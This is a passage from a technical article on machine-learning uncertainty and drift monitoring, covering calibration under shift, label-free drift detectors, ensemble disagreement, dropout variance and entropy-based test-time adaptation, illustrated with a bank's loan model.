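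The improvement also did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on pictures of skin lesions and then distorted the pictures, calibration error rose with the error rate again, even for ConvNeXt. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar data, which a bank that trains a model on its own loan records does not have.

With satellite images, a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 frozen encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. On clear images from two datasets, calibration error was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. At the heaviest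 cloud level, accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule for withholding low-confidence predictions withheld almost none.

This is partly because distortion changed the satellite encoders' output less than the other encoders' output, but removed just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier's confidence depends on the image only through this output, so it can't respond to a change that the output doesn't reflect. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not solve the problem. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoder fixed for all these methods, so the members of an ensemble all failed to detect the same changes. A Gaussian process on top of the encoder roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images.

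In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or laboratory staining method. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, regardless of calibration method. Fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

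For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues improved temperature scaling under shift by adding unrelated texture images to the data used to choose the temperature. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well, but calibration on unshifted data often got worse. The same temperature applies to every input, so a value that suits strongly shifted images makes the model's confidence too low on ordinary ones.

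The 2019 result on temperature scaling therefore still holds. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, a recent model, by 0.034 at the strongest distortion, compared with no scaling. Ensembles of separately trained models also still help, but calibration error no longer rises with every shift. Better training may reduce it further. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method that had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of distortion on two sets of photographs.

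Uncertainty can also rise when accuracy does not fall. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) examines ViLU, which estimates the uncertainty of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On images in unfamiliar styles, CLIP can stay as accurate as before or improve, while ViLU's estimates degrade because it can treat a new style as if it were new content. A monitor using these estimates could raise a false alarm.

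### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An operator with several separately trained models can also estimate accuracy from how often their predicted labels agree. Let qₖ(x) be the share of training runs whose model assigns class k to input x. Two independent runs disagree on x with probability

1 − Σₖ qₖ(x)²

If the correct label is Y, a single run gets x wrong with probability 1 − q_Y(x). The averages of these two quantities are equal if the shares are calibrated. This means that among all cases in which a share q of the runs votes for a class, that class is correct with frequency q. Then

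E[q_Y] = Σₖ E[qₖ · 1(Y = k)] = Σₖ E[qₖ²]

where 1(Y = k) is 1 if the correct class is k and 0 otherwise. The disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs then gives the expected error rate of a single model.

Suppose all runs give the same answer for 80% of the bank's applicants and split evenly between "repay" and "default" for the other 20%. Two runs then disagree on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of applicants. If the unanimous answers are always right and half of the disputed applicants default, each run's error rate is also 10%. If 5% of the unanimous answers then become wrong, the error rate rises to 14%, but the disagreement rate stays at 10%.

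Estimating error from disagreement among models misses mistakes that all the models share, and it requires the vote shares to stay calibrated after a shift. Training the models independently reduces shared mistakes but cannot remove those that come from the training data. Disagreement can also shrink as training continues, without a matching gain in accuracy. An operator who has checked agreement against accuracy on several past shifts has more reason to trust the method on the next shift, if it resembles those.

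### Uncertainty as a trigger for retraining

In 2021, Baier and colleagues proposed Uncertainty Drift Detection, which uses a frozen network's uncertainty to decide when to retrain it. For each input, the network makes many predictions with dropout switched on. The monitor averages these predictions, computes the entropy of the average, and feeds that entropy to ADWIN in place of the true errors. Either a rise or a fall in uncertainty can trigger an alarm, as *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) notes. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) uses the same design but measures uncertainty by the variance across an ensemble.

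This entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, so it can rise when more cases are hard to predict, even if the model has learned their probabilities correctly. Retraining would not help with such cases.

Winter and colleagues tested the idea with five estimators: the plain network, dropout, an ensemble of three, SWAG and ASH, which switches off 60% of the activations in a late layer. The seven streams came from chemical sensors, an electricity market, time-lapse images in changing weather and four sets of insect recordings with artificial drift. Each model trained on the first 5% of a stream. After each alarm, it retrained on that data plus the latest 1% of the stream. The researchers repeated every experiment five times.

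On the electricity stream, the plain network's Matthews correlation was 0.178 without retraining and 0.424 with 11 retrainings. Retraining improved every method's score on every stream. SWAG was better calibrated than the plain network, but its average score over the seven streams was only slightly higher, at 0.426 compared with 0.423.

The alarm in these experiments needed no labels, but the retraining used labels for the latest 1% of the stream. If labels take a year to arrive, the bank can't retrain on this month's applicants when an alarm sounds.

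Winter and colleagues also ran a control experiment that deserves more attention than their main result. On each stream, they retrained the model as many times as SWAG had triggered retraining, but at evenly spaced or random times. The table gives the resulting correlation scores.

| Stream | Retrainings | Never retrained | Timed by uncertainty | Evenly spaced | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
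| Gas sensors | 52 | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| Rialto (time-lapse) | 52 | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Insects, abrupt | 6 | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.484 |
| Insects, incremental | 4 | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.293 |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 25 | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| Insects, incremental and recurring | 21 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.320 |

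Retraining timed by uncertainty clearly beat evenly spaced retraining on three streams and clearly lost on two. Winter and colleagues count Rialto as a near tie, although even spacing was ahead there by 0.015, several times the standard deviation between runs. On average, retraining timed by uncertainty raised the score by 0.133 over never retraining. Evenly spaced retraining raised it by 0.118, nearly nine tenths as much, without using information about when uncertainty changed.

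The comparison somewhat favors the fixed schedule, because its number of retrainings came from SWAG. An operator without a detector would have to choose that number in advance. The results also suggest that timing may matter more for some kinds of drift, though seven streams are too few to confirm this. Timing the retrainings helped on the insect stream with abrupt drift, where there is a definite moment to detect, but made no difference on the stream with purely incremental drift.

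### Why better accuracy does not prove detection

A model trained on the first 5% of a changing stream becomes outdated, so retraining it on recent data will usually improve its accuracy, regardless of what triggered the retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore say that people commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they infer, as they usually do, that higher accuracy means the detector successfully detected drift.

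On the electricity stream in Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiments, repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time, because successive labels are often the same. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, reached 86.3% when it was reset every 60 samples and 82.3% when ADWIN triggered the resets, even though ADWIN had access to the true errors. On the insect stream with abrupt drift, however, ADWIN's resets gave 63.2% and the fixed schedule only 54.2%. That stream has six classes, and 60 samples are not much for learning them.

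Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that detecting drift by comparing windows is an ill-posed problem, because a detector has to split the stream into an older and a newer part, and its estimate of the change depends on where it splits. In their example, the mean of a Gaussian rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the window in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5. Splitting it at step 90 gives about 4.5 and 9.5, which is closer to the final mean of 10 but further from the initial mean of 0. An adaptive window such as ADWIN's tries many splits, but no single split can represent a distribution that keeps changing.

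They also object that nobody can check most alarms on real streams, and that even when an alarm is correct, the operator cannot tell from it what changed or whether it matters. In their experiments on 11 streams, random forests retrained periodically without drift detection performed about as well as specialised stream learners. When the stream learners had to update at the same intervals, one of the two periodically retrained forests had the highest accuracy on every stream.

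The argument is strongest when retraining is cheap and labels arrive quickly, as they did in these experiments. A bank with scarce labels may still need to decide when a retraining is worth its cost. It can also define the problem more narrowly. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, replaces the question of whether anything has changed with whether a measure of quality has moved beyond a tolerance Δ:

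|μ(t) − g| > Δ

Here μ(t) is the measure at time t and g is the baseline. With enough data, a test with Δ = 0 would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is rarely worth acting on. Heinrichs estimates μ(t) with a smooth curve and allows for correlation between successive readings. In the limit of frequent observations, the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays below a chosen level. The measure can be accuracy or, without labels, the model's confidence, but in that case the guarantee covers changes in confidence, not in the error rate.

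### Recent label-free detectors

Some recent detectors use the model's confidence less directly. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that trains a second classifier to judge the deployed one. The detector first trains this classifier briefly on the original labelled data. The deployed model then labels a batch of new inputs, and the second classifier continues training on those labelled with high confidence. If its scores differ enough from those it had on the original data, the detector flags the deployed model for retraining.

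They tested this detector and a related one on wireless device location and faulty wireless links, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts that the detector finds, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The detectors scored 0.88 to 0.94 for location and 0.80 to 1.00 for links, up to 0.24 above the best of ADWIN, CUSUM and another classical detector. F1 measures detection directly, so it avoids the problem of judging a detector by accuracy after retraining.

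However, the drift in these tests came from new classes, such as locations absent from the training data, which also changed the inputs. Like any label-free monitor, the detector can't find concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. It may also miss confident mistakes. If the deployed model assigns every signal from a new location to a single known location, the second classifier can learn this wrong rule and score well on it.

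Other detectors don't use the model at all. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* splits the training data, a reference set and the new data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. On large datasets, this is much faster than repeatedly shuffling all the data. Because the test doesn't use the model's predictions, retraining doesn't change its results for a given set of batches. But it also can't show whether a change in the inputs makes the model worse.

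*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) had earlier combined both approaches. Its monitor takes a vote among six signals, including the model's uncertainty, the distance between old and new inputs, and the error rate on cases whose labels have arrived. The late labels can reveal a concept drift that the other signals missed, but only after the delay.

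### The baseline after a retraining

Every retraining produces a model with its own normal level of uncertainty. In the figures from Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt had an error rate of 0.14 and a calibration error of 0.094, which implies an average uncertainty of about 0.23 if the model is underconfident throughout. The Vision Transformer had a higher error rate, 0.18, but its average uncertainty can't have been above 0.22. An operator who replaced the Vision Transformer with ConvNeXt would then see uncertainty rise while errors fell. Temperature scaling can also raise or lower average uncertainty without changing any predictions.

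A monitor that keeps the old baseline may therefore raise an alarm because of the retraining itself. ADWIN can do this even after it discards the older part of its window, because the newer part still contains readings from the old model. Xu and Klabjan avoid the problem by restarting all their monitoring after each retraining. For each signal, they compare the running average with its lowest level since monitoring began, so without a restart they would be comparing the new model with the old model's best period.

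After each restart, the monitor must estimate a new baseline from fresh readings, and errors in that estimate affect every later comparison. Heinrichs's guarantee requires the baseline to be more precise than the estimates compared with it. Frequent retraining leaves little data for estimating the baseline. The Rialto stream has 82,250 samples, and the plain network in Winter and colleagues' main experiment retrained 43 times, so each model was in use for fewer than 1,800 samples on average.

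A restart can also hide slow deterioration. Suppose the bank's uncertainty signal always equals its error rate, and the monitor allows a rise of 0.03 above the baseline. Between retrainings the error rate rises by 0.02, and each retraining reverses only half of this. Each new model then starts 0.01 higher than the last one did, and the monitor resets its baseline to that level. After 20 retrainings the error rate is 0.20 higher than at the start, but the monitor has never raised an alarm.

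With accuracy, the bank could prevent this by keeping a fixed target, because an error rate of 0.16 means the same for every model. An average uncertainty of 0.16 does not. The bank can instead run each new model on a reference set before deployment and monitor the difference

average uncertainty on new applicants − average uncertainty on the reference set

This removes most of the difference between models in their normal level of uncertainty. The model must not have trained on the reference cases, since networks are often more confident about their training examples.

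The choice of reference set then determines which changes remain visible. In the earlier example, the share of self-employed applicants rose from 30% to 40% and the correct average uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.22. With a reference set from before the change, the difference stays at 0.02 after every retraining, even if each new model handles the new mix as well as possible. With a recent reference set, the difference returns to zero and no longer shows the long-term rise in risk. The bank can keep both sets, using the recent one to detect sudden changes and the old one to detect slow changes. When late labels arrive, it can also compare the error rate with a fixed limit.

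## What happens to ensemble disagreement and dropout variance as training continues?

The members of an ensemble disagree because they start from different random weights and may process the training data in different orders. With further training, their predictions can converge without becoming more accurate, which is a case of signal suppression. Dropout variance, by contrast, may hardly shrink at a fixed dropout rate, however much data the network has learned from.

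### Agreement on a hedged prediction

In the construction by Young described earlier, all the data are of type A, while a hidden bit decides the labels of type B. In a noisy version, a type B label equals the hidden bit with probability 0.9. Anyone who knew the bit would predict a label of 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Without the bit, the best prediction is 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference in entropy between these two states of knowledge:

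log 2 − h(0.1) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

Here h is the entropy of a two-way choice, and a nat is 1.44 bits. Type A examples do not change this uncertainty, as in the original version.

An ensemble would measure this correctly if half its members predicted 0.1 and the other half 0.9, but training does not produce such members. Young's networks learn from a long series of short tasks. Each task has its own hidden bit, some type A data and one type B label to predict. Over all tasks, half of the type B labels are 1, so a network that predicts 1 with probability q has an average log loss of

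−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.5. Every member that trains well ends up predicting 0.5, and the disagreement goes to zero.

Young's Theorem 5 generalizes this result. It assumes that the networks can represent the best possible prediction given the data, that no other prediction has an equally low average loss, and that training approaches the best prediction from any random start. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, change continuously with the predictions, and equal zero when all members agree, as the entropy formula does. Under these assumptions, disagreement tends to zero as training continues for an ensemble of any size, while the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't change.

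In Young's experiment, each task contained 12 coin flips as its type A data. Young trained ensembles of eight networks, each with 32 hidden units, and repeated the experiment ten times. The average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Even the early disagreement came from the random initial weights and was unrelated to the hidden bit. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, because half of the type B labels really are 1.

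The assumptions suit models that learn from many related tasks and then make predictions for a new dataset without retraining, but not an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one dataset. If the bank has never lent to some group of applicants, its networks have no labels from that group, so the loss does not push their predictions for it towards 0.5 or any other value.

### Disagreement left over from initialization

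Young's Theorem 6 is closer to the bank's situation. It covers linear regression with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, y their labels and w the weights. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w in the direction

Xᵀ(y − Xw)

This is always a combination of the training inputs, so training can't change the part of w that is perpendicular to all of them. Let P_N be the projection onto these perpendicular directions. If every initial weight is an independent draw with variance α², the variance of the fully trained members' predictions for a new input x is

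α² ‖P_N x‖²

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and label 2. Training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second unchanged. For the input (1, 1), each ensemble member predicts 2 plus its own initial second weight, so the variance across members is α², where α is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The variance is 0.01 if α is 0.1, and 1 if α is 1.

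A Bayesian model that gives each weight a prior variance of τ² has a posterior variance of τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's disagreement therefore has the right size only if the initial scale α equals τ, but developers usually choose α to make training work well. Young tested the formula with 256 linear models that had 60 weights and 20 training examples, at initial scales from 0.03 to 10. The measured variance matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%.

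In this setting, further training can't push disagreement below a floor. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero, removes the floor. In the perpendicular directions, the data don't affect the weights, so a decay of strength λ shrinks the difference between two members by a factor of e^(−λt) over training time t. With λ = 0.01, only 5% of the initial difference is left at t = 300. With weight decay, the loss has a single minimum that all members approach, much as in Theorem 5.

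Real deep ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems describe. Their members are nonlinear and often stop training early, and their loss has many minima. Young's results show that disagreement can depend on the training procedure more than on what the data leave unknown, but they don't predict how much the members of a particular ensemble will disagree.

### Members that learn from the same stream

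Linear models also show what can happen when an ensemble keeps learning from labelled examples. Suppose two members receive the same example (x, y) and take a gradient step with learning rate η. Each adds η(y − wᵀx)x to its weights. If Δ is the difference between their weights, then after the step it is

Δ − η(xᵀΔ)x

The label has cancelled out, so the disagreement, like the Bayesian variance in linear regression, depends only on the inputs. With a small enough learning rate, the distance between the two sets of weights never grows. If interest rates rise and familiar applicants start to default more often, both models are wrong at first and then relearn, but their disagreement follows the same path as it would have without the change. Replaying old examples doesn't change this, provided both models replay the same ones.

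The cancellation is exact only for linear models with squared error. In a neural network, the labels can affect how much the ensemble members disagree, so this effect has to be measured.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured ensemble disagreement as the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. Beyond about 25 bytes of training data per parameter, disagreement changed little with longer training. This differs from the collapse in Young's experiment, but it doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because the theorem assumes that a model can represent the best possible prediction, and small language models can't.

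Training these models on the same data in the same order also reduced their disagreement only slightly. Pairs that differed in both initial weights and data order disagreed about 4% more, on average, than pairs that differed only in initial weights.

Sharing a starting checkpoint cost them much more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model, saved it partway and continued from the saved version with the remaining data in a different order. When the original and the continuation had 62.5% of their training in common, they kept only 25% to 38% of the disagreement between independently trained models. Over a range of branching points, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

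0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training in common. Branching halfway loses about 63%, and extrapolating the formula to 90% gives a loss of 82%. Low-rank adapters, which freeze the shared network and train only small matrices added to it, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

If a bank copies last week's model five times and trains each copy on this week's labels, the copies will share nearly all their training and could agree on an unfamiliar applicant simply because they inherited the same answer. The bank would keep more disagreement by storing five separately initialized models and updating each from its own previous version.

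Ravanbakhsh and colleagues drew their training data from a fixed source. Neither their work nor Young's experiment followed an ensemble through repeated updates on a changing stream or tested a replay buffer, a store of old examples that are mixed with new ones during training. These results therefore don't show how much disagreement an ensemble would retain after several years of weekly updates.

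Uncertainty can also rise during successful training. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) analyzes a simple model that makes a two-way choice and gradually assigns more probability to the right answer. The model's epistemic uncertainty rises until that probability reaches 0.5, then falls as the model becomes confidently correct. A monitor that treats every rise in uncertainty as a warning would raise an alarm while such a model was improving.

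### Larger models and graph networks

Replacing a model with a larger one can also lower disagreement. In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by roughly 17% to 37%. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same but disagreement fell, even on pictures of clothing, which belonged to none of the classes.

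Despite this, disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better as width increased, as measured by AUROC. It still ranked the unfamiliar pictures above the familiar ones, but the gap between their averages narrowed. An alarm threshold that worked for the small networks could therefore miss the same shift in larger ones.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already act as an ensemble by averaging many internal parts. If single networks have independent errors with variance v, the error of a 12-network average has variance v/12, so two such averages agree much more closely than two single networks. Kirsch observed this effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups and comparing the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, they disagreed less, and their disagreement became somewhat less useful for identifying images from an unfamiliar dataset.

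Kirsch also selected ten different sets of weights within one wide digit classifier. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. But the selection rewarded differences between the sets, so this result is only weak evidence that the original network works by averaging them. Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

Lower disagreement in a larger model is partly justified, because larger models usually make better predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid into the part that combining ensemble members removes and the part that all members share. The shared part fell faster with model size, so disagreement made up a growing fraction of the avoidable loss. Disagreement was also higher on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas than on ordinary web text. This suggests that disagreement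 in large language models can still rise on unfamiliar inputs, even if it is usually low.

The evidence is less encouraging for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items. A bank might use one to look for fraud among accounts linked by payments. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed. On the classification tasks, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did. Earlier studies of image models had found gains of about 20%.

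The ensemble did particularly badly at predicting traffic speeds on a road network. Its negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors (lower is better), was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that predicted the same broad distribution for every road. The ensemble's average predictions were more accurate than the baseline's, but its uncertainty was far too low. A graph network that used a Bayesian method instead scored 1.32.

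Vieira and colleagues also trained networks on loosely connected parts of two graphs and tested them on densely connected parts. On one graph, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 on ordinary test data to 0.36 on the densely connected parts. On the other, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.62 to 0.47. But the ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%, which suggests that the members still agreed as their errors grew.

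Vieira and colleagues link this agreement to smoothing, the tendency of graph networks to make similar predictions for neighbours. Suppose three accounts form a chain, and every member has learned the labels 0 and 2 at its ends. If a member predicts 1 + e for the middle account, the squared differences across the two links add up to

(1 + e)² + (1 − e)² = 2 + 2e²

If smoothing keeps the average of this sum at or below 2.5, the average of e² can't exceed 0.25. When the members fit their training labels exactly, the general bound is

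total variance of predictions ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where ρ limits the average sum of squared differences, E_min is the smallest sum that fits the labels, and λ measures how well the graph connects unlabelled accounts to labelled ones. The true label of the middle account does not enter the bound. If it were 5, the members would still agree on a value near 1.

### Why dropout variance does not shrink with data

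Dropout uses a single network, so there are no separate members that could converge. Take a linear model that switches off each input with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p to keep the average prediction unchanged. Let mᵢ be 0 if input i is off and 1 if it is on. A single pass predicts

Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ mᵢ / (1 − p)

Each mᵢ has variance p(1 − p). Dividing by (1 − p)² gives p/(1 − p), so the dropout variance is

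p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ² xᵢ²

With p = 0.1 and a single input with w = x = 1, the dropout variance is 0.11. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so if training arrives at the same weight, the variance is 0.11 after either ten examples or ten million. By contrast, the posterior variance of a mean would be about a million times smaller after the larger sample.

More data of the same kind does not change the weight either. On average, training with dropout for this model minimizes (y − w)² + w²/9, the squared error plus the dropout variance, so the best weight is 0.9 times the average label. If the average label triples, the weight eventually triples too, and the dropout variance rises from 0.11 to 1. The variance stays at 1 after the model has adapted because it depends on the size of the weight.

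In a 2016 note, *Risk versus uncertainty in deep learning*, Ian Osband objected to treating the spread of dropout predictions as a Bayesian posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the note's derivation but kept its conclusion. They prove that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged for any network with a fixed dropout rate, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow. In their example of estimating a mean with 100 equally weighted units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is always one thirtieth of the prediction.

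This can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, and bases each choice on one random dropout pass. Osband and colleagues show that the agent will keep choosing the worse machine at some minimum rate forever.

Gal and Ghahramani had derived dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference. In reply to the problem of fixed rates, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, argued that the dropout rate should itself adapt to the data. They describe a fixed rate as a "degeneracy", because the network can then lower its uncertainty only by shrinking weights that it needs for its predictions. Their method learns the rate by minimizing

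average prediction loss + (1/N) · penalty

where N is the number of training examples. The penalty includes a term that favours rates near 0.5. As N grows, the penalty counts for less and the learned rate falls.

In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The measured epistemic uncertainty also fell. If the weights stayed the same, this change in rates would reduce the factor p/(1 − p) from about 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, a modest reduction for a thousandfold increase in data.

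*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's estimates of epistemic uncertainty all fell within a fairly narrow range, consistent with Osband's objection. It notes that such estimates may still be good enough for choosing the most uncertain input, which requires only a ranking. A drift alarm, however, needs the average estimate to change when the system drifts.

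Tuning the rate makes dropout behave more like a Bayesian posterior, which can give it the same fault under drift. If N counts every example the bank has ever collected, the penalty that pushes the rate up keeps weakening even after old examples stop being relevant. The bank could instead set N to the number of recent examples. This would stop the penalty from weakening, but would not by itself make the variance respond to a change.

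### Anchoring and randomized priors

If weight decay makes ensemble members converge by pulling all their weights towards zero, developers can instead pull each member's weights towards their own random starting values, which is known as anchoring. In the earlier example with two weights, the second weight would then stay at its initial value however long training continued.

Osband and colleagues proposed randomized prior functions as an alternative. Each member k predicts

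fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

where fₖ is a trainable network and pₖ is a random network whose weights never change. Suppose two members have fixed parts of 0.5 and −0.3 for a familiar applicant whose label is 2. Their trainable parts learn 1.5 and 2.3, and both members predict 2. For an unfamiliar applicant, the fixed parts also differ, but no label teaches the trainable parts to cancel the difference.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, anchoring and prior functions both give exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, as long as each member also trains on labels with fresh random noise added. Osband and colleagues found that the two methods performed differently in neural networks. They used a task in which an agent moves down an N × N grid and earns a reward only if it makes the right choice at every step. An agent that explores at random needs about 2^N attempts to learn this. Only the ensemble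 with prior functions scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Anchoring gave little or no benefit over bootstrapping alone, which they suggest is because constraining a network's many weights has too little effect on its output.

Prior functions also helped an agent learn to swing up and balance a pole, a task on which the other methods earned no positive reward. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that prior functions significantly improved an ensemble's joint predictions for several inputs.

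These tests measured exploration and prediction, not drift detection, but they are relevant to covariate shift because they reward uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The developer still has to choose the scale of the prior functions. On the pole task, agents with small-scale priors gave up too early, and those with large-scale priors took longer to learn.

Neither method solves the problem of concept drift, because in the linear case both reproduce the posterior variance that ignores the labels.

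### Diversity penalties and bootstrapped data

A diversity penalty trains ensemble members to make different predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied one to pairs of models that had branched late from a common checkpoint. At full strength, it increased disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' own predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra benefit from combining them. The pairs still disagreed less than independently trained models did. More disagreement is therefore not always a better signal, since here it came mostly from the members' predictions getting worse.

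Bootstrapping gives each member a different random sample of the training data. Osband and colleagues illustrate its main weakness with eleven inputs between −1 and 1. The last label is 5 and the rest are 0. Members trained on the same data barely disagree anywhere. Bootstrapped members disagree strongly to the right of the data because some samples omit the 5. They hardly disagree to the left, where every sample contains only zeros. Similarly, if every self-employed applicant so far has repaid, no resample contains a self-employed defaulter. Adding prior functions restores some disagreement in such regions.

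Dwaracherla and colleagues found that bootstrapping adds to the benefit of prior functions when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. An operator can check how much disagreement comes from the data and how much from randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) does this by training a separate ensemble on each bootstrapped dataset and measuring the disagreement within and between ensembles.

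Unlike prior functions in the linear case, bootstrapping can make disagreement change when the labels change. Suppose all members estimate a single mean and have settled on 0 when every new label becomes 3. Without bootstrapping, every member uses each label with a learning rate of 0.05. With bootstrapping, each member counts each label twice or not at all, with equal probability, so its rate at each step is 0.1 or 0. The average error is the same for both ensembles. The table gives disagreement as the standard deviation of the members' estimates in a large ensemble.

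| Labels since the change | Average error | Disagreement, same labels | Disagreement, bootstrapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.09 |

The bootstrapped members relearn at different speeds, so they disagree for a while. But their disagreement starts to rise only when new labels arrive, and the prediction errors then reveal the change sooner, as in the earlier Bayesian example. The bank could still use the disagreement to find current applications for which the members have not finished relearning, and send them to a human reviewer.

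## What happens when a model updates itself by lowering its own entropy?

Without labels, a model can't learn from its errors, so many methods of test-time adaptation use its own uncertainty as the training signal. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version. For each batch of inputs, Tent makes predictions, computes their average entropy and takes a gradient step that lowers it. The updated model then handles the next batch.

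Tent changes only the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal features. For a feature x, such a layer computes

γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Tent re-estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each batch, and the gradient step changes the scale γ and shift β. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it tracked error on distorted photographs. Predictions with lower entropy were right more often, and stronger distortions raised both entropy and loss. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of this gain came from re-estimating μ and σ, which alone cut the error rate to 17.3%. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the entropy steps reduced the error rate from 49.9% to 44.0%. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits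 was tested on house numbers, a much larger shift, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Lower entropy without a better answer

Suppose the bank's model distinguishes only between default and repayment. It computes a raw score z, called a logit, and the probability of default is p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive logit means that the model predicts default. The entropy in nats is

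H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Therefore

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent on the entropy changes the logit z by an amount proportional to z p(1 − p). This has the same sign as z, so each step moves z further from zero. The change is zero at z = 0, largest near |z| = 1.5, where the model gives its answer a probability of 0.82, and small again when the model is almost certain.

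An applicant who will default might have a logit of −0.4, so the model gives default a probability of 0.40 and wrongly predicts repayment. If entropy steps move the logit to −3, the probability of default falls to 0.05 and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.19 nats. The answer is still wrong, and its log loss has risen from 0.91 to 3.05. If many wrong answers change this way, the result is signal suppression, in which the average entropy falls but the error rate does not.

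Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, express the underlying problem as a lemma. For every logit z,

H(σ(z)) = H(σ(−z))

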